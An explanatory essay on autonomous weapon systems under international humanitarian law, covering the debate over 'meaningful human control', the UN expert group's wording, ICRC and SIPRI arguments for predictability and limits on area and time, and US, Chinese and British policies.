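# Predictability and limits on time and space as conditions for human control of autonomous weapons

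## Autonomous weapons and the idea of human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. A weapon does not have to be advanced to meet this definition. A naval mine that explodes when a ship passes over it qualifies, and so does a ship's anti-missile gun in automatic mode. Since 2014, government experts have discussed such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty adopted in 1980 whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Much of the debate there concerns human control, meaning how far the people who use an autonomous weapon must still determine what it does, and how they could do so.

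The definition follows the wording of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that initiated the Geneva Conventions. Its 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, also describes how such a weapon works. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, weight or an electromagnetic signal. The weapon applies force when the readings match a stored pattern. Artificial intelligence may do the matching, but a simple fuse can do it too.

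A commander who wants to destroy the radars that guide an enemy's air defences might launch a loitering munition, an explosive drone that waits over an area until it finds a target. She gives it a search area, two hours of flight and the signal of one type of radar. Later, a radar in the area switches on, and the munition detects a matching signal and dives. At launch, the commander knew what kind of object she wanted to hit, but not which radar would switch on, when or where it would do so, or whether anyone would have parked a car beside it by then. By contrast, a gunner who fires a shell at a map reference chooses the place and time of the strike, although the shell may miss.

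*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a report by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), already listed the Harpy, a loitering munition that searches a wide area, among deployed systems that operate without human approval of each specific target.

### Target profiles

The stored pattern is the weapon's target profile. It describes a class of objects, never an individual one, using only features that a sensor can measure, such as the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, or its speed and direction. An anti-vehicle mine has one of the simplest profiles, a weight on a pressure plate, which a bus full of passengers also matches.

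How serious this problem is depends on the target. According to the ICRC, a profile built from the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship. A profile for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over carries a high risk of matching similar trucks in which civilians are fleeing. The sensor may work perfectly in both cases, but the truck is a lawful target because of how it is being used at the time, which cannot be determined from its shape.

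### What falls outside the definition

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon. The British government told parliament in 2012 that its armed Reaper drone was not autonomous because the flight crew had to command every use of its weapons, a statement reproduced in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013). Such an aircraft may navigate by itself, but the ICRC does not count autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a target that a person has already picked, because neither determines what the weapon attacks.

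Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Such a decision-support system might scan drone footage and propose a list of buildings, but a person decides whether to attack any of them. In practice the difference can be small, since an operator who approves every proposal within seconds adds little to the machine's output. To deal with this, a UN draft of July 2024 extended its description of autonomous weapons to systems that need only nominal human input after activation. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed the sentence as a guard against loopholes and bad-faith readings.

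### Three arrangements of human involvement

People in the field commonly sort weapons by where the human stands in relation to the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target.

When a person is in the loop, they approve each attack. Some sentry guns that guard borders and facilities may be able to select and attack people by themselves, but according to the ICRC (2016), remote operators apparently still decided whether to fire the ones in use at the time. A weapon used this way is not operating as an autonomous weapon.

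A weapon with a person on the loop attacks by itself while that person supervises and can stop it. Examples include guns that defend ships against missiles, and active protection systems that defend vehicles against incoming projectiles. The ICRC reports that a human operator supervises almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time, though mines are the main exception.

When a person is out of the loop, nobody can intervene after launch. The ICRC gives the example of encapsulated torpedoes, which lie still underwater for long periods and can then attack autonomously. Communicating with an underwater weapon to deactivate it is particularly difficult.

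These labels describe how a weapon is used more than what type of hardware it is. Many weapons have several modes, and if the enemy jams a supervised munition's radio link, the munition moves from the second arrangement to the third without anyone deciding that it should. The labels also do not show whether the supervisor has enough time and information to do anything useful. UNIDIR similarly called the loop a "somewhat ambiguous" concept because it does not measure the quality of the control.

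### The legal rules in the background

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Three of its rules come up often in discussions of these weapons.

- **Distinction:** those who attack must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives.
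- **Proportionality:** they must not launch an attack that they may expect to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions in attack:** they must do everything feasible to verify targets, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the other two rules.

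All three rules bind people and states, and a machine cannot follow them on anyone's behalf. The commander with the loitering munition must therefore apply them at launch to strikes whose time and place she does not know. The ICRC and others base most of their case for limits on this difficulty.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on harm from weapons, introduced the term in April 2013 in an argument with the British government. A defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had just assured parliament that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". But two years earlier, a Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described a drone that looks for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, and had called it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensors.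 According to the note, this would be "entirely legal" provided the controlling system appropriately assessed the principles of IHL and the rules of engagement were satisfied.

Article 36 pointed out that nobody envisaged a weapon for which no human had set any parameters. If setting parameters were enough, every weapon would count as under human control and the minister's promise would exclude nothing. Article 36 used the adjective "meaningful" to set a stricter standard, with three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed a given object, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. This control had to extend over *individual attacks*. One attack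 might include several target objects, but a weapon that went on to further attacks, each needing its own timely judgement, would be beyond meaningful control.

The same paper discussed difficult cases among weapons already in service, including anti-missile guns on ships. It noted that the argument for their lawfulness rested on the operator both understanding how the sensor works and controlling where and for how long it is active. Much of the later debate develops this observation.

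In November 2013, Article 36 asked diplomats what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013). Many states found the idea useful at the CCW's expert meeting the following May, but it became less precise as it spread. UNIDIR observed that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so listeners could not tell whether the control was supposed to cover the weapon, its targeting functions or each strike. People also disagreed about what "control" required. Some thought an operator had to watch the system and make every critical decision, while others thought that good design and reliable, predictable functioning could suffice. The analyst Paul Scharre, whom UNIDIR cites, objected that large numbers of existing and uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum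 standards proposed at that meeting.

In *Evaluating human control*, Article 36 called the term "meaningful" a placeholder for the recognition that some human control is necessary, and said that "sufficient", "adequate" or "necessary" could be used instead.

### How the UN drafts came to their own phrase

The CCW discussions take place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which decides by consensus, so any participating state can block a word. From 2024 its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked through successive drafts known as the rolling text. The July 2024 version used the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", without the word "control". Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that by 8 November 2024 the draft included a prohibition on weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The two nouns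 changed places during 2025, and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, has the wording most people now quote, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

The phrase combines American and British wording. American policy since 2012 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while British ministers had promised human control. "Context-appropriate" allows the amount and timing of control to vary with the weapon and the situation. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegations whether the term acknowledged that people could sometimes exercise judgement and control more indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target.

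Some campaigners treat the new phrase and the old one as interchangeable. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) uses both and adds that "the characterization is more important than the specific term". The United States, however, rejected "human control" outright in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Its delegation argued that existing IHL contains no such standard and that a fixed formula could restrict legitimate military capabilities, and it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

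At the group's last session, which ended on 4 September 2026, the chair reversed the word order again, to "control and human judgement". An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the delegates' reasoning. Israel's delegate said that "human judgement and control", read as a single concept, could be interpreted to mean that a person must control the system continuously while it operates. The British delegate welcomed the change because human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force applies. Greece preferred the old order but could accept the new one. The group adopted its report by consensus, including a requirement for control and human judgement. Turkey stated for the record that the words created no new legal standard and did not call for constant direct control.

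### Control before launch and during operation

The dispute over word order reflects a disagreement about *when* control has to happen. In 2016, the ICRC distinguished three stages: the development of the weapon, the decision to activate it, and its operation, when it selects and attacks targets. People exercise control in the first two stages when they design and test the system, choose the target profile, area and time, and decide whether to launch. The open question was whether this control could make up for little or no human control in the third.

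States still disagree about what human control requires. Singapore told the September 2026 session that a proposal to keep human judgement effective throughout a weapon's operation contradicted the notion of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could hardly intervene meaningfully. Canada said that control could be direct or indirect and could come before or during an attack, depending on circumstances. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC's delegate said that IHL does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself, but does require people to control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack.

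Control over a weapon's effects depends on three conditions, which recur in different words from UNIDIR's 2014 paper to the ICRC's 2025 paper. The weapon must behave predictably, so that the people responsible can foresee its actions and their effects where they use it. It must operate only within a limited area and for a limited time. And a person must be able to intervene in time to stop it while it is operating.

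Predictability and limits on time and space are mainly settled before launch. UNIDIR described predictability as largely a product of the weapon's function and of the space and time in which it is used, so a munition that is predictable over open sea for ten minutes may not be predictable over a town for six hours. Human intervention is the only one of the three conditions that people exercise during operation, and an enemy can prevent it by jamming communications. The ICRC accordingly asks for it "to the maximum extent feasible". Where it is not feasible, the ICRC would require an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, which has to be built in before launch.

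## Why control is said to require predictable behaviour and limits on time and space

The case for predictability and for limits on time and space starts from the law on attacks, and it has three premises:

1. People must judge whether each attack they launch is lawful.
2. They can do so only if they can foresee the attack's effects with reasonable certainty.
3. Their foresight gets worse as the weapon covers a larger area, stays active for longer and meets more varied circumstances.

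If all three are true, people may use an autonomous weapon only when it behaves predictably and when it operates in a small enough area, for a short enough time, that they can foresee what it might do. Being able to intervene lets them respond to changes that nobody could foresee at launch.

### The duty to judge each attack

The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I, which was added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. Its Article 57 sets out the rule on precautions and addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The duties include verifying targets, choosing weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and cancelling or suspending an unlawful attack. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but the ICRC regards these duties as customary law, which binds every state.

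All of these duties require assessments that, according to the first premise, only people can make. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, give two reasons. First, the rule on proportionality compares expected civilian harm with an expected military advantage, and there is no fixed exchange rate between the two that a programmer could write down. Second, the legal status of a person or object depends on context. A house may be a military objective while enemy soldiers use it, and it becomes a civilian object again after they leave. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected from attack if he steals for his own profit, but loses that protection during the theft if he is stealing to help the enemy.

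Both reasons are much stronger for houses, trucks and people than for incoming missiles or warships, which are military by nature. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a commander may sometimes reasonably assume, when she switches a weapon on, that everything matching its target profile will be a military objective. She is then judging a class of objects in advance, and whether that is good enough depends on how well she can foresee what the weapon will do.

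### Why a judgement needs foreseeable effects

Article 51(4) of the Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks and describes three forms: (a) attacks not aimed at a specific military objective, (b) attacks using a weapon or method that cannot be aimed at one, and (c) attacks using a weapon or method whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Biological weapons are a standard example of (c), because infection spreads wherever carriers take it. The ICRC reads point (c) as including any weapon whose effects people cannot control in time or space.

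Limiting a weapon's effects requires anticipating them. According to the ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024), this is implicit in the wording of the rules, which require attackers to be able to direct a weapon at a military objective, limit its effects, and form reasonable expectations about civilian harm and military advantage. A commander who does not know what will trigger her weapon can do none of these things, and the ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind.

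Whether a weapon passes this test can depend on where it is used. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that attacks a certain type of troop carrier. If the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it, activating it there would be an indiscriminate attack, even though its use in an empty desert might be lawful. Some weapons fail everywhere because nobody can predict how they will behave in the conditions they were designed for. The ICRC considers this likely for weapons that use machine learning to change their own targeting after launch.

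The commander must be satisfied that every strike her munition *could* make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any point in the flight, after allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. She does not have to know which radar it will hit. She must know what the sensors measure, how the target profile is defined, how darkness, weather, jamming or decoys affect the weapon, and how it might malfunction. Boulanin and colleagues add that she needs to understand its inner workings only well enough to predict how it will operate and with what consequences. They ask for reasonable certainty rather than complete predictability because engineers cannot foresee how any weapon of this kind will behave in every possible situation.

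In its position on autonomous weapon systems, the ICRC (2021) also asks that people be able to explain a strike afterwards. If nobody can say why the weapon hit a particular person or object, it is hard to hold anyone accountable for an unlawful attack.

### How foresight gets worse with area and time

A commander's assessment is most accurate when she makes it. After that, the weapon may come across objects she did not know about, and the facts she did know may change, for example when soldiers leave a building or civilians move in next door. The ICRC expects more and bigger changes when a weapon covers more ground, stays active for longer or operates where events move quickly.

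Suppose, for illustration, that civilian trucks matching the target profile turn up at random, on average once every thousand hours in each square kilometre. The chance that at least one appears while the weapon is watching is 1 − e^(−*rAT*), where *r* is the arrival rate per square kilometre, *A* is the area and *T* is the time. If the weapon watches ten square kilometres for one hour, the chance is about 1 per cent. If the area and the time are each ten times larger, the chance is about 63 per cent.

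The arrival rate matters as much as the area and duration of the search. In a town where one matching truck appears in each square kilometre every hour on average, a weapon that searches one square kilometre for ten minutes has a 15 per cent chance of encountering one. Over empty sea, the rate may be so close to zero that a long search over a wide area adds little risk.

The third premise therefore supports limits that depend on the place and the target profile, but not a single maximum area or flight time for all weapons. Boulanin and colleagues likewise hold that the duration and area IHL permits depend on the nature of the weapon and its location, among other factors. Neither they nor the ICRC measures how quickly foresight declines in a real operation. Their general reasoning is plausible, but a commander must still find the figures for her own case.

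This premise also has an ethical version. Boulanin and colleagues describe a growing distance "in time, space and understanding" between a person's decision to use force and the consequences. A weapon may strike days after someone switched it on, in a place that person never considered. The strike then reflects the person's intention less closely, and the person may feel less responsible for it.

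### What counts as one attack

The first premise is about *each attack*, so its force depends on what counts as one attack. Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This is easy to apply to a gunner who fires one shell, but harder to apply to an armed drone that can strike several targets over many hours, because the definition does not specify when an attack begins or how to count attacks.

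On one interpretation, an attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. By then no person is deciding anything, so nobody can carry out the duty to judge the attack unless a supervisor is watching. Boulanin and colleagues hold that the attack begins at activation, because from then on the weapon directly endangers anything in its area that matches the target profile, whether or not its sensors have found it yet. The idea comes from the debate about mines. In a 1982 survey by the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, members generally felt that there is an attack whenever a mine directly endangers a person.

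The ICRC also treats the attack as starting when the weapon is activated, because people can make the legal assessments only before the weapon starts selecting targets by itself. If the attack is already under way while the weapon searches, a commander has the Article 57 duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack during the whole search, even if the munition circles for six hours.

Whether several strikes count as one attack or as separate attacks matters most for proportionality. Suppose a drone destroys four tanks in one night without harming any civilians, then hits a nearly empty supply truck and kills a family beside it. Taken alone, the last strike may well be disproportionate. If the whole night counts as one attack, the commander can weigh the family's deaths against the destruction of four tanks and a truck, and the harm may no longer look excessive. If the drone roamed over a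 province for a week and all its strikes counted as one attack, the military gains could outweigh almost any civilian loss, and the only human judgement would be the decision to begin. Article 36's demand in 2013 for control over *individual attacks* would rule this out.

States have a legal basis for assessing several strikes together. Ten states, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have declared that they assess military advantage from the attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for related strikes. For example, a commander who sends loitering munitions against several radars as part of a coordinated assault on an air-defence system may consider what each strike contributes to the assault. But the ICRC insists that even such an attack must be a finite event with defined limits, and that the commander must weigh unrelated strikes separately. It counts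 each time the weapon selects and engages a specific person or object as a separate attack, even though they all begin with the same activation. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ, so this is a proposed interpretation and not settled law.

The ICRC's interpretation keeps the rule intact but makes the commander's task hard, because she must judge several attacks before any of them has a target. If the weapon may make two strikes within ten minutes on a stretch of road she has just observed, assessing all possible strikes comes close to assessing each one. If it may strike anywhere in a province for a week, her assessment would be little more than a guess. The word "each" in the first premise therefore has meaning only if the area, duration and number of strikes are limited.

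### From the argument to three types of control

In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For all others it recommended a combination of restrictions, including limits on duration, geographical scope and scale of use. It said those limits should enable human judgement and control "in relation to a specific attack". The paper on IHL that the ICRC first published in October 2025 makes the same recommendations and derives them from each of the rules on attacks in turn.

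According to the ICRC, armed forces already work within such limits. They switch most of these weapons to autonomous mode only for short periods, many of the weapons stay in one place, and users mostly keep civilians out of the area. This is good evidence that the limits are workable for defending a ship against missiles, but weaker evidence that they are workable for loitering munitions, whose military value depends partly on searching a large area for a long time.

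Boulanin and colleagues sort the available measures into three types of control:

- **The weapon's parameters of use:** the types of target, the area and duration of operation, the number and effects of its munitions, and fail-safe mechanisms that stop it if it malfunctions or leaves its area.
- **The environment:** fences, warnings, or exclusion zones at sea and in the air that keep civilians away while the weapon is active.
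- **Human–machine interaction:** supervision by people who can veto a strike, take over or switch the weapon off.

Control over the parameters limits what the weapon could do, and control over the environment limits what it could meet, so the commander can foresee more at launch. Human–machine interaction helps when her assumptions turn out to be wrong. One type of control can partly compensate for a weakness in another. For example, if the enemy is likely to jam the radio link, the commander has to rely more on a narrow target profile and a fail-safe mechanism.

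The study grew out of a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where participants discussed fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, varying the presence of civilians, the target profile, the sensors, the communication links and the use of machine learning. No single combination of measures suited every scenario. The study concludes that most situations require all three types of measure, but that live supervision might be unnecessary in some narrow cases involving objects, where the other two already give the user enough certainty. These conclusions are based on expert opinion about the fictional scenarios, without any weapons tests.

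The participants disagreed about why the measures were needed. Some thought better technology would eventually make most of them unnecessary, because a more sophisticated weapon would need less control from its user. Others thought IHL limits autonomy, because it requires people to make judgements however capable the weapon is. In practice, both groups accepted all three types of control as the minimum to expect of users. A state can therefore agree to limits on area and time without accepting that only people can ever make the legal judgements, although it may want to relax those limits later.

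### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from "guidance control", a concept in the philosophical debate on free will. Roughly, people have guidance control over an action, and can be morally responsible for it, if the action comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. The paper derives two conditions for human control over a machine from this concept.

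The first is *tracking*, which requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, which applies the account to cars, distinguishes this from control in engineering. Engineers usually look at the causal link between a controller and a machine, such as how quickly a vehicle responds to the steering wheel. Tracking concerns how far the machine's behaviour changes when the controller's reasons change.

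The second condition, *tracing*, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one designer or user with a "proper moral understanding". The phrase comes from the 2018 paper, as quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of physicians who work with decision-support software.

The commander with the loitering munition illustrates both conditions. She wants to destroy a radar, but not if a family has parked beside it. Her munition responds to the radar signal but cannot respond to the family, so it tracks only some of her reasons. She can make up for this by restricting it to a place and time where families are unlikely to be present. She meets the tracing condition if she understands what the munition can and cannot detect and accepts responsibility for sending it.

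On this account, limits on area and time compensate for what a machine cannot respond to. A weapon that detected the family and broke off the attack would need less restriction, and one that responded to every relevant reason might need hardly any. The account is therefore closer to the view of those in Stockholm who expected technology to reduce the need for control. It also does not support simply adding a human supervisor. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) points out that involving a person does not guarantee that the person is effective, particularly when the system works at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities.

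The account leaves open whose reasons a weapon should track. An armed force wants to win and protect its own soldiers, while civilians near the target want to survive. A weapon could track the armed force's reasons perfectly without tracking the civilians' reasons at all. IHL partly resolves this by specifying which civilian interests commanders must take into account.

### Does the law require control, or only lawful results?

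The United States argued in March 2026 that existing IHL contains no standard of human control. Russia likewise holds that existing law is sufficient and that states should choose their own forms of control. If IHL requires only that attacks hit lawful targets without excessive civilian harm, a weapon that reliably does this is lawful no matter how little its user knows about individual strikes. That would contradict the first premise, that people must judge each attack.

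The text of the Protocol does not support such a narrow reading. The proportionality rule concerns the harm that attackers *expect*, and Article 57 sets out what they must do before and during an attack. A commander who fires blindly into a town breaks the law even if she happens to kill only soldiers. If she takes every feasible precaution and civilians die in an accident she could not have foreseen, she may have complied with it. Lawful results are therefore not enough. A commander must also assess the expected harm and take precautions, and she cannot carry out these duties if she cannot foresee what her weapon will do.

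The objection is stronger against particular forms of control. Even the ICRC asks for control over a weapon's effects, not direct control over the weapon at every stage. The Protocol mentions neither a maximum flight time nor a live video link. Boulanin and colleagues note that views differ on how far existing law requires their three types of control, and the ICRC wants a new treaty partly because states disagree about this.

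The disagreement may also be narrower than it appears from the speeches. The ICRC's 2024 submission quotes a 2023 report by the UN expert group, which stated that control "is needed to uphold compliance with international law". The group decides by consensus, so neither country blocked the sentence. The same submission lists a 2023 Russian working paper among the documents that stress the importance of human control. The two governments mainly resist a separate international standard on the form that control must take.

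### Weapons that nobody can recall

Critics of the argument ask why autonomous weapons should need stricter limits than shells, missiles and mines, which armed forces have used for generations. A gunner cannot call back a shell, many missiles fly to their targets without further orders, and a mine may lie in the ground for years. The critics accept that people must judge attacks, but doubt that delay and loss of contact make that judgement inadequate.

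Shells and missiles aimed at a fixed point differ from autonomous weapons because someone has chosen their target. Boulanin and colleagues call the uncertainty about an autonomous weapon "fundamentally different" from the ordinary fog of war, because its user chooses neither the specific target nor the time and place of the strike. An officer who plans a missile strike on a command bunker can study that bunker and its surroundings. Circumstances may still change during the flight, and a longer flight makes the missile more like an autonomous weapon in this respect, but all the officer's uncertainty concerns one place.

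Mines are themselves autonomous weapons and can remain active long after people have forgotten why they were laid, so they do not support the objection. The ICRC cites them as a warning. Armed forces used mines with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons, and civilians suffered badly. States responded with restrictions and later a treaty banning mines that target people.

The comparison does show that an attack can be lawful even when the user cannot recall the weapon. An argument that treated contact with the weapon as essential would also rule out ordinary artillery. The case for limits has to rest on what the user can foresee, which does differ between shells and radar-hunting munitions.

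### Unpredictable soldiers

Soldiers panic, misread orders and sometimes commit crimes. A commander can lawfully send a platoon into a village even though she cannot foresee every shot, so it seems odd to require predictability from a machine. This casts doubt on the second premise, which links judgement to foreseeable effects.

IHL, however, binds a soldier directly, so he is more than a means by which the commander applies force. When he sees a man raise his hands, he must decide whether the man is surrendering, and a court can try him if he shoots someone who is. The commander does not have to foresee every shot because the soldier judges each one when he fires it. When an autonomous weapon strikes, nobody else makes that judgement unless a supervisor has the time and information to do so, and the commander's assessment at launch may therefore be the only one.

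The ICRC argues that one should compare people who use ordinary weapons against targets they choose with people who use autonomous weapons against targets they do not specifically choose, rather than compare people with machines. It concludes that autonomous weapons worsen the difficulties commanders already have in anticipating the effects of their attacks. The comparison is the right one, because a person bears the legal duty in both cases. The conclusion is less secure, since the ICRC derives it from how these weapons work and offers no data on actual errors. People using ordinary weapons also cause harm that nobody foresaw, as when a tired gunner picks the wrong vehicle on a blurred screen.

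The objection does show that the argument cannot require perfect predictability. An army may use an autonomous weapon whose behaviour is somewhat uncertain, just as it may use artillery that sometimes misses. The second premise withstands the objection because it requires only reasonable certainty.

### A machine that distinguishes targets better

Proponents of autonomous weapons also argue that machines might comply with IHL better than people do. Sensors do not tire, and software has no fear or desire for revenge. If a weapon could recognise protected people and objects more accurately than a soldier, limiting its use could lead to more civilian deaths. This argument challenges the first premise, because a human might not be the best judge of a target. It also challenges the third, because a weapon that detected changes around it might remain safe over larger areas and longer periods.

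The ICRC replies that autonomous weapons make targeting less precise, because the user replaces a decision about a particular object with a generalised profile. It adds that limits on autonomy do not prevent armed forces from using the same technology to improve accuracy. A person could use a better sensor to choose a target and then order the strike. This answers the objection wherever a person has time to decide, but not when a ship's crew faces a salvo of missiles or when the enemy has cut the radio link.

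Another reply is that tests can show a machine to be better only in conditions like those tested. A weapon that distinguishes tanks from tractors more accurately than a gunner in tests may not do so with different vehicles, terrain or weather, or against an enemy using decoys that were not tested. An army that relies on the weapon's accuracy therefore has a reason to confine it to conditions like those tested, which again means predictable behaviour and a bounded area. Correctly identifying a tank also does not settle whether attacking it is justified, given the deaths expected in the house next to it.

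Within such bounds, the objection is strong. Article 57 obliges attackers to choose the means that avoid or minimise civilian harm. If an army had good evidence that an autonomous weapon would endanger fewer civilians than its other options in a particular attack, this duty would count in favour of using it. The argument from foresight allows for this, since it sets conditions on the use of autonomous weapons and does not prohibit them all.

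Some critics would still object because they are concerned with how the decision to use force is made. Boulanin and colleagues point out that a soldier who may lawfully shoot can decide not to, out of restraint or mercy, whereas an autonomous weapon strikes whenever the sensor data match the target profile. Even a weapon programmed to hold its fire at the sight of a white flag would lack this discretion in situations its programmers had not anticipated, and limits on area or time would not restore it. Applied strictly, this view would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those used against uninhabited military targets such as missiles and drones.

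## What existing policies and draft international rules require

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A legal adviser who has to approve the commander's loitering munition can still compare it with several texts, but only some of them are binding.

| Text | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| Treaties and customary rules of IHL | The parties to each treaty, and all states where a rule is customary |
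| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 edition) | The US Department of Defense |
| British policy on artificial intelligence in defence (2022) | The British armed forces and defence ministry, as government policy |
| China's working paper (2022) | Nobody, because it states a negotiating position |
| The UN expert group's report (September 2026) | Nobody, although the group adopted it by consensus |
| The review conference's mandate (November 2026) | The expert group, as a programme of work |

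### The American directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons at every stage from design and development to use in combat, as an annotated copy from the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) shows. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. They include "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target that someone chose before launch.

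One clause covers two of the limits the ICRC wants. Testing, training and doctrine must ensure that a weapon completes its engagements within a time frame and geographic area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The geographic limit was added in 2023. The 2012 wording, reproduced in an undated copy of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, mentions only the time frame.

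The clause would limit the commander's munition to two hours within the search area she entered. If no radar switched on in that time, the munition could keep searching only if she approved an extension, such as another hour. If the enemy had jammed the radio link, it would have to end the mission.

The clause contains no figures, and its standard is the commander's own intentions. A commander who intended a munition to search a whole province for a week would comply if it stopped on time. The directive separately requires users to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. That requirement could rule out the week-long search, because the commander could hardly foresee the strikes.

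A second clause covers lost communications, but only for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If the link degrades or fails, such a weapon must not select and engage targets that no authorised operator has already selected. For example, if an enemy jams the radio link to an armed drone whose pilot chooses each target, the drone may finish attacking a target the pilot has already chosen but may not choose the next one. This stops jamming from turning a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one. The clause does not require a weapon that the department has approved as autonomous to stop attacking when it loses contact.

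Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases from sudden or massed attacks are exempt. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

The directive is an internal order, so other states cannot invoke it and the department can change it without a vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service described it as current American policy in February 2024. A reviewer in late 2026 would need to check for later amendments or a new edition before relying on the 2023 text.

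### China and the United Kingdom

In July 2022 China gave the UN expert group a working paper that divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. It listed five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

- The weapon carries a sufficiently lethal payload.
- No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
- Nobody can terminate the operation once it has started.
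- The weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its own functions beyond human expectations.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, hardly any real weapon is unacceptable. A manufacturer could keep a weapon out of the category by adding an off switch. The commander's munition would also fall outside the category, because it attacks only matching radars and does not learn during flight.

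China's standard for acceptable weapons is much stricter. They may be highly autonomous, but they must be reliable and manageable, comply with IHL, and allow people to suspend them at any time. People cannot suspend a munition that has lost its radio link, so it would not be clearly acceptable, but it would not be unacceptable either. The fifth characteristic of unacceptable weapons relates to predictability, but the paper sets no limit on area or duration.

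In its June 2022 policy paper on artificial intelligence in defence, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, the British government called weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" unacceptable. That involvement could mean supervising the system in real time or setting its operational parameters beforehand. The second option revives the 2013 dispute, in which Article 36 objected that humans set some parameters for every weapon. The policy does not specify how narrow the parameters must be, so the commander's munition might satisfy it with a search area of ten square kilometres or ten thousand.

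### What the expert group means by a lethal autonomous weapon system

The GGE's report of September 2026 describes a weapon system covered by its proposed rules as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" (paragraph 25, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, without intervention by a human operator.

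Before the adoption, the chair stated for the record how the group understood this paragraph, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of 4 September. Whether a system qualifies depends on what it can do, and the group did not adopt proposals to consider its purpose or primary function. A sentry gun with an autonomous mode therefore seems to qualify even while its operator approves every shot.

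The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets from a category. If staff officers choose a particular tank formation and send a weapon against it, people have determined the targets. If they specify only a class of objects and the weapon finds the targets within it, the system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. The commander's munition therefore counts as one, because she chose a type of radar.

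The international lawyer Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that the words "operating together" make it less clear which components are covered. Earlier drafts required the components to be *functionally integrated*, which in his view covered only parts that a weapon needed to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not be covered, he says, because the battery can fire without it. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same thing. Sari doubts this because modern forces connect many sensors, computers and weapons, and the parts of the network that find, confirm and attack a target may change from one attack to the next.

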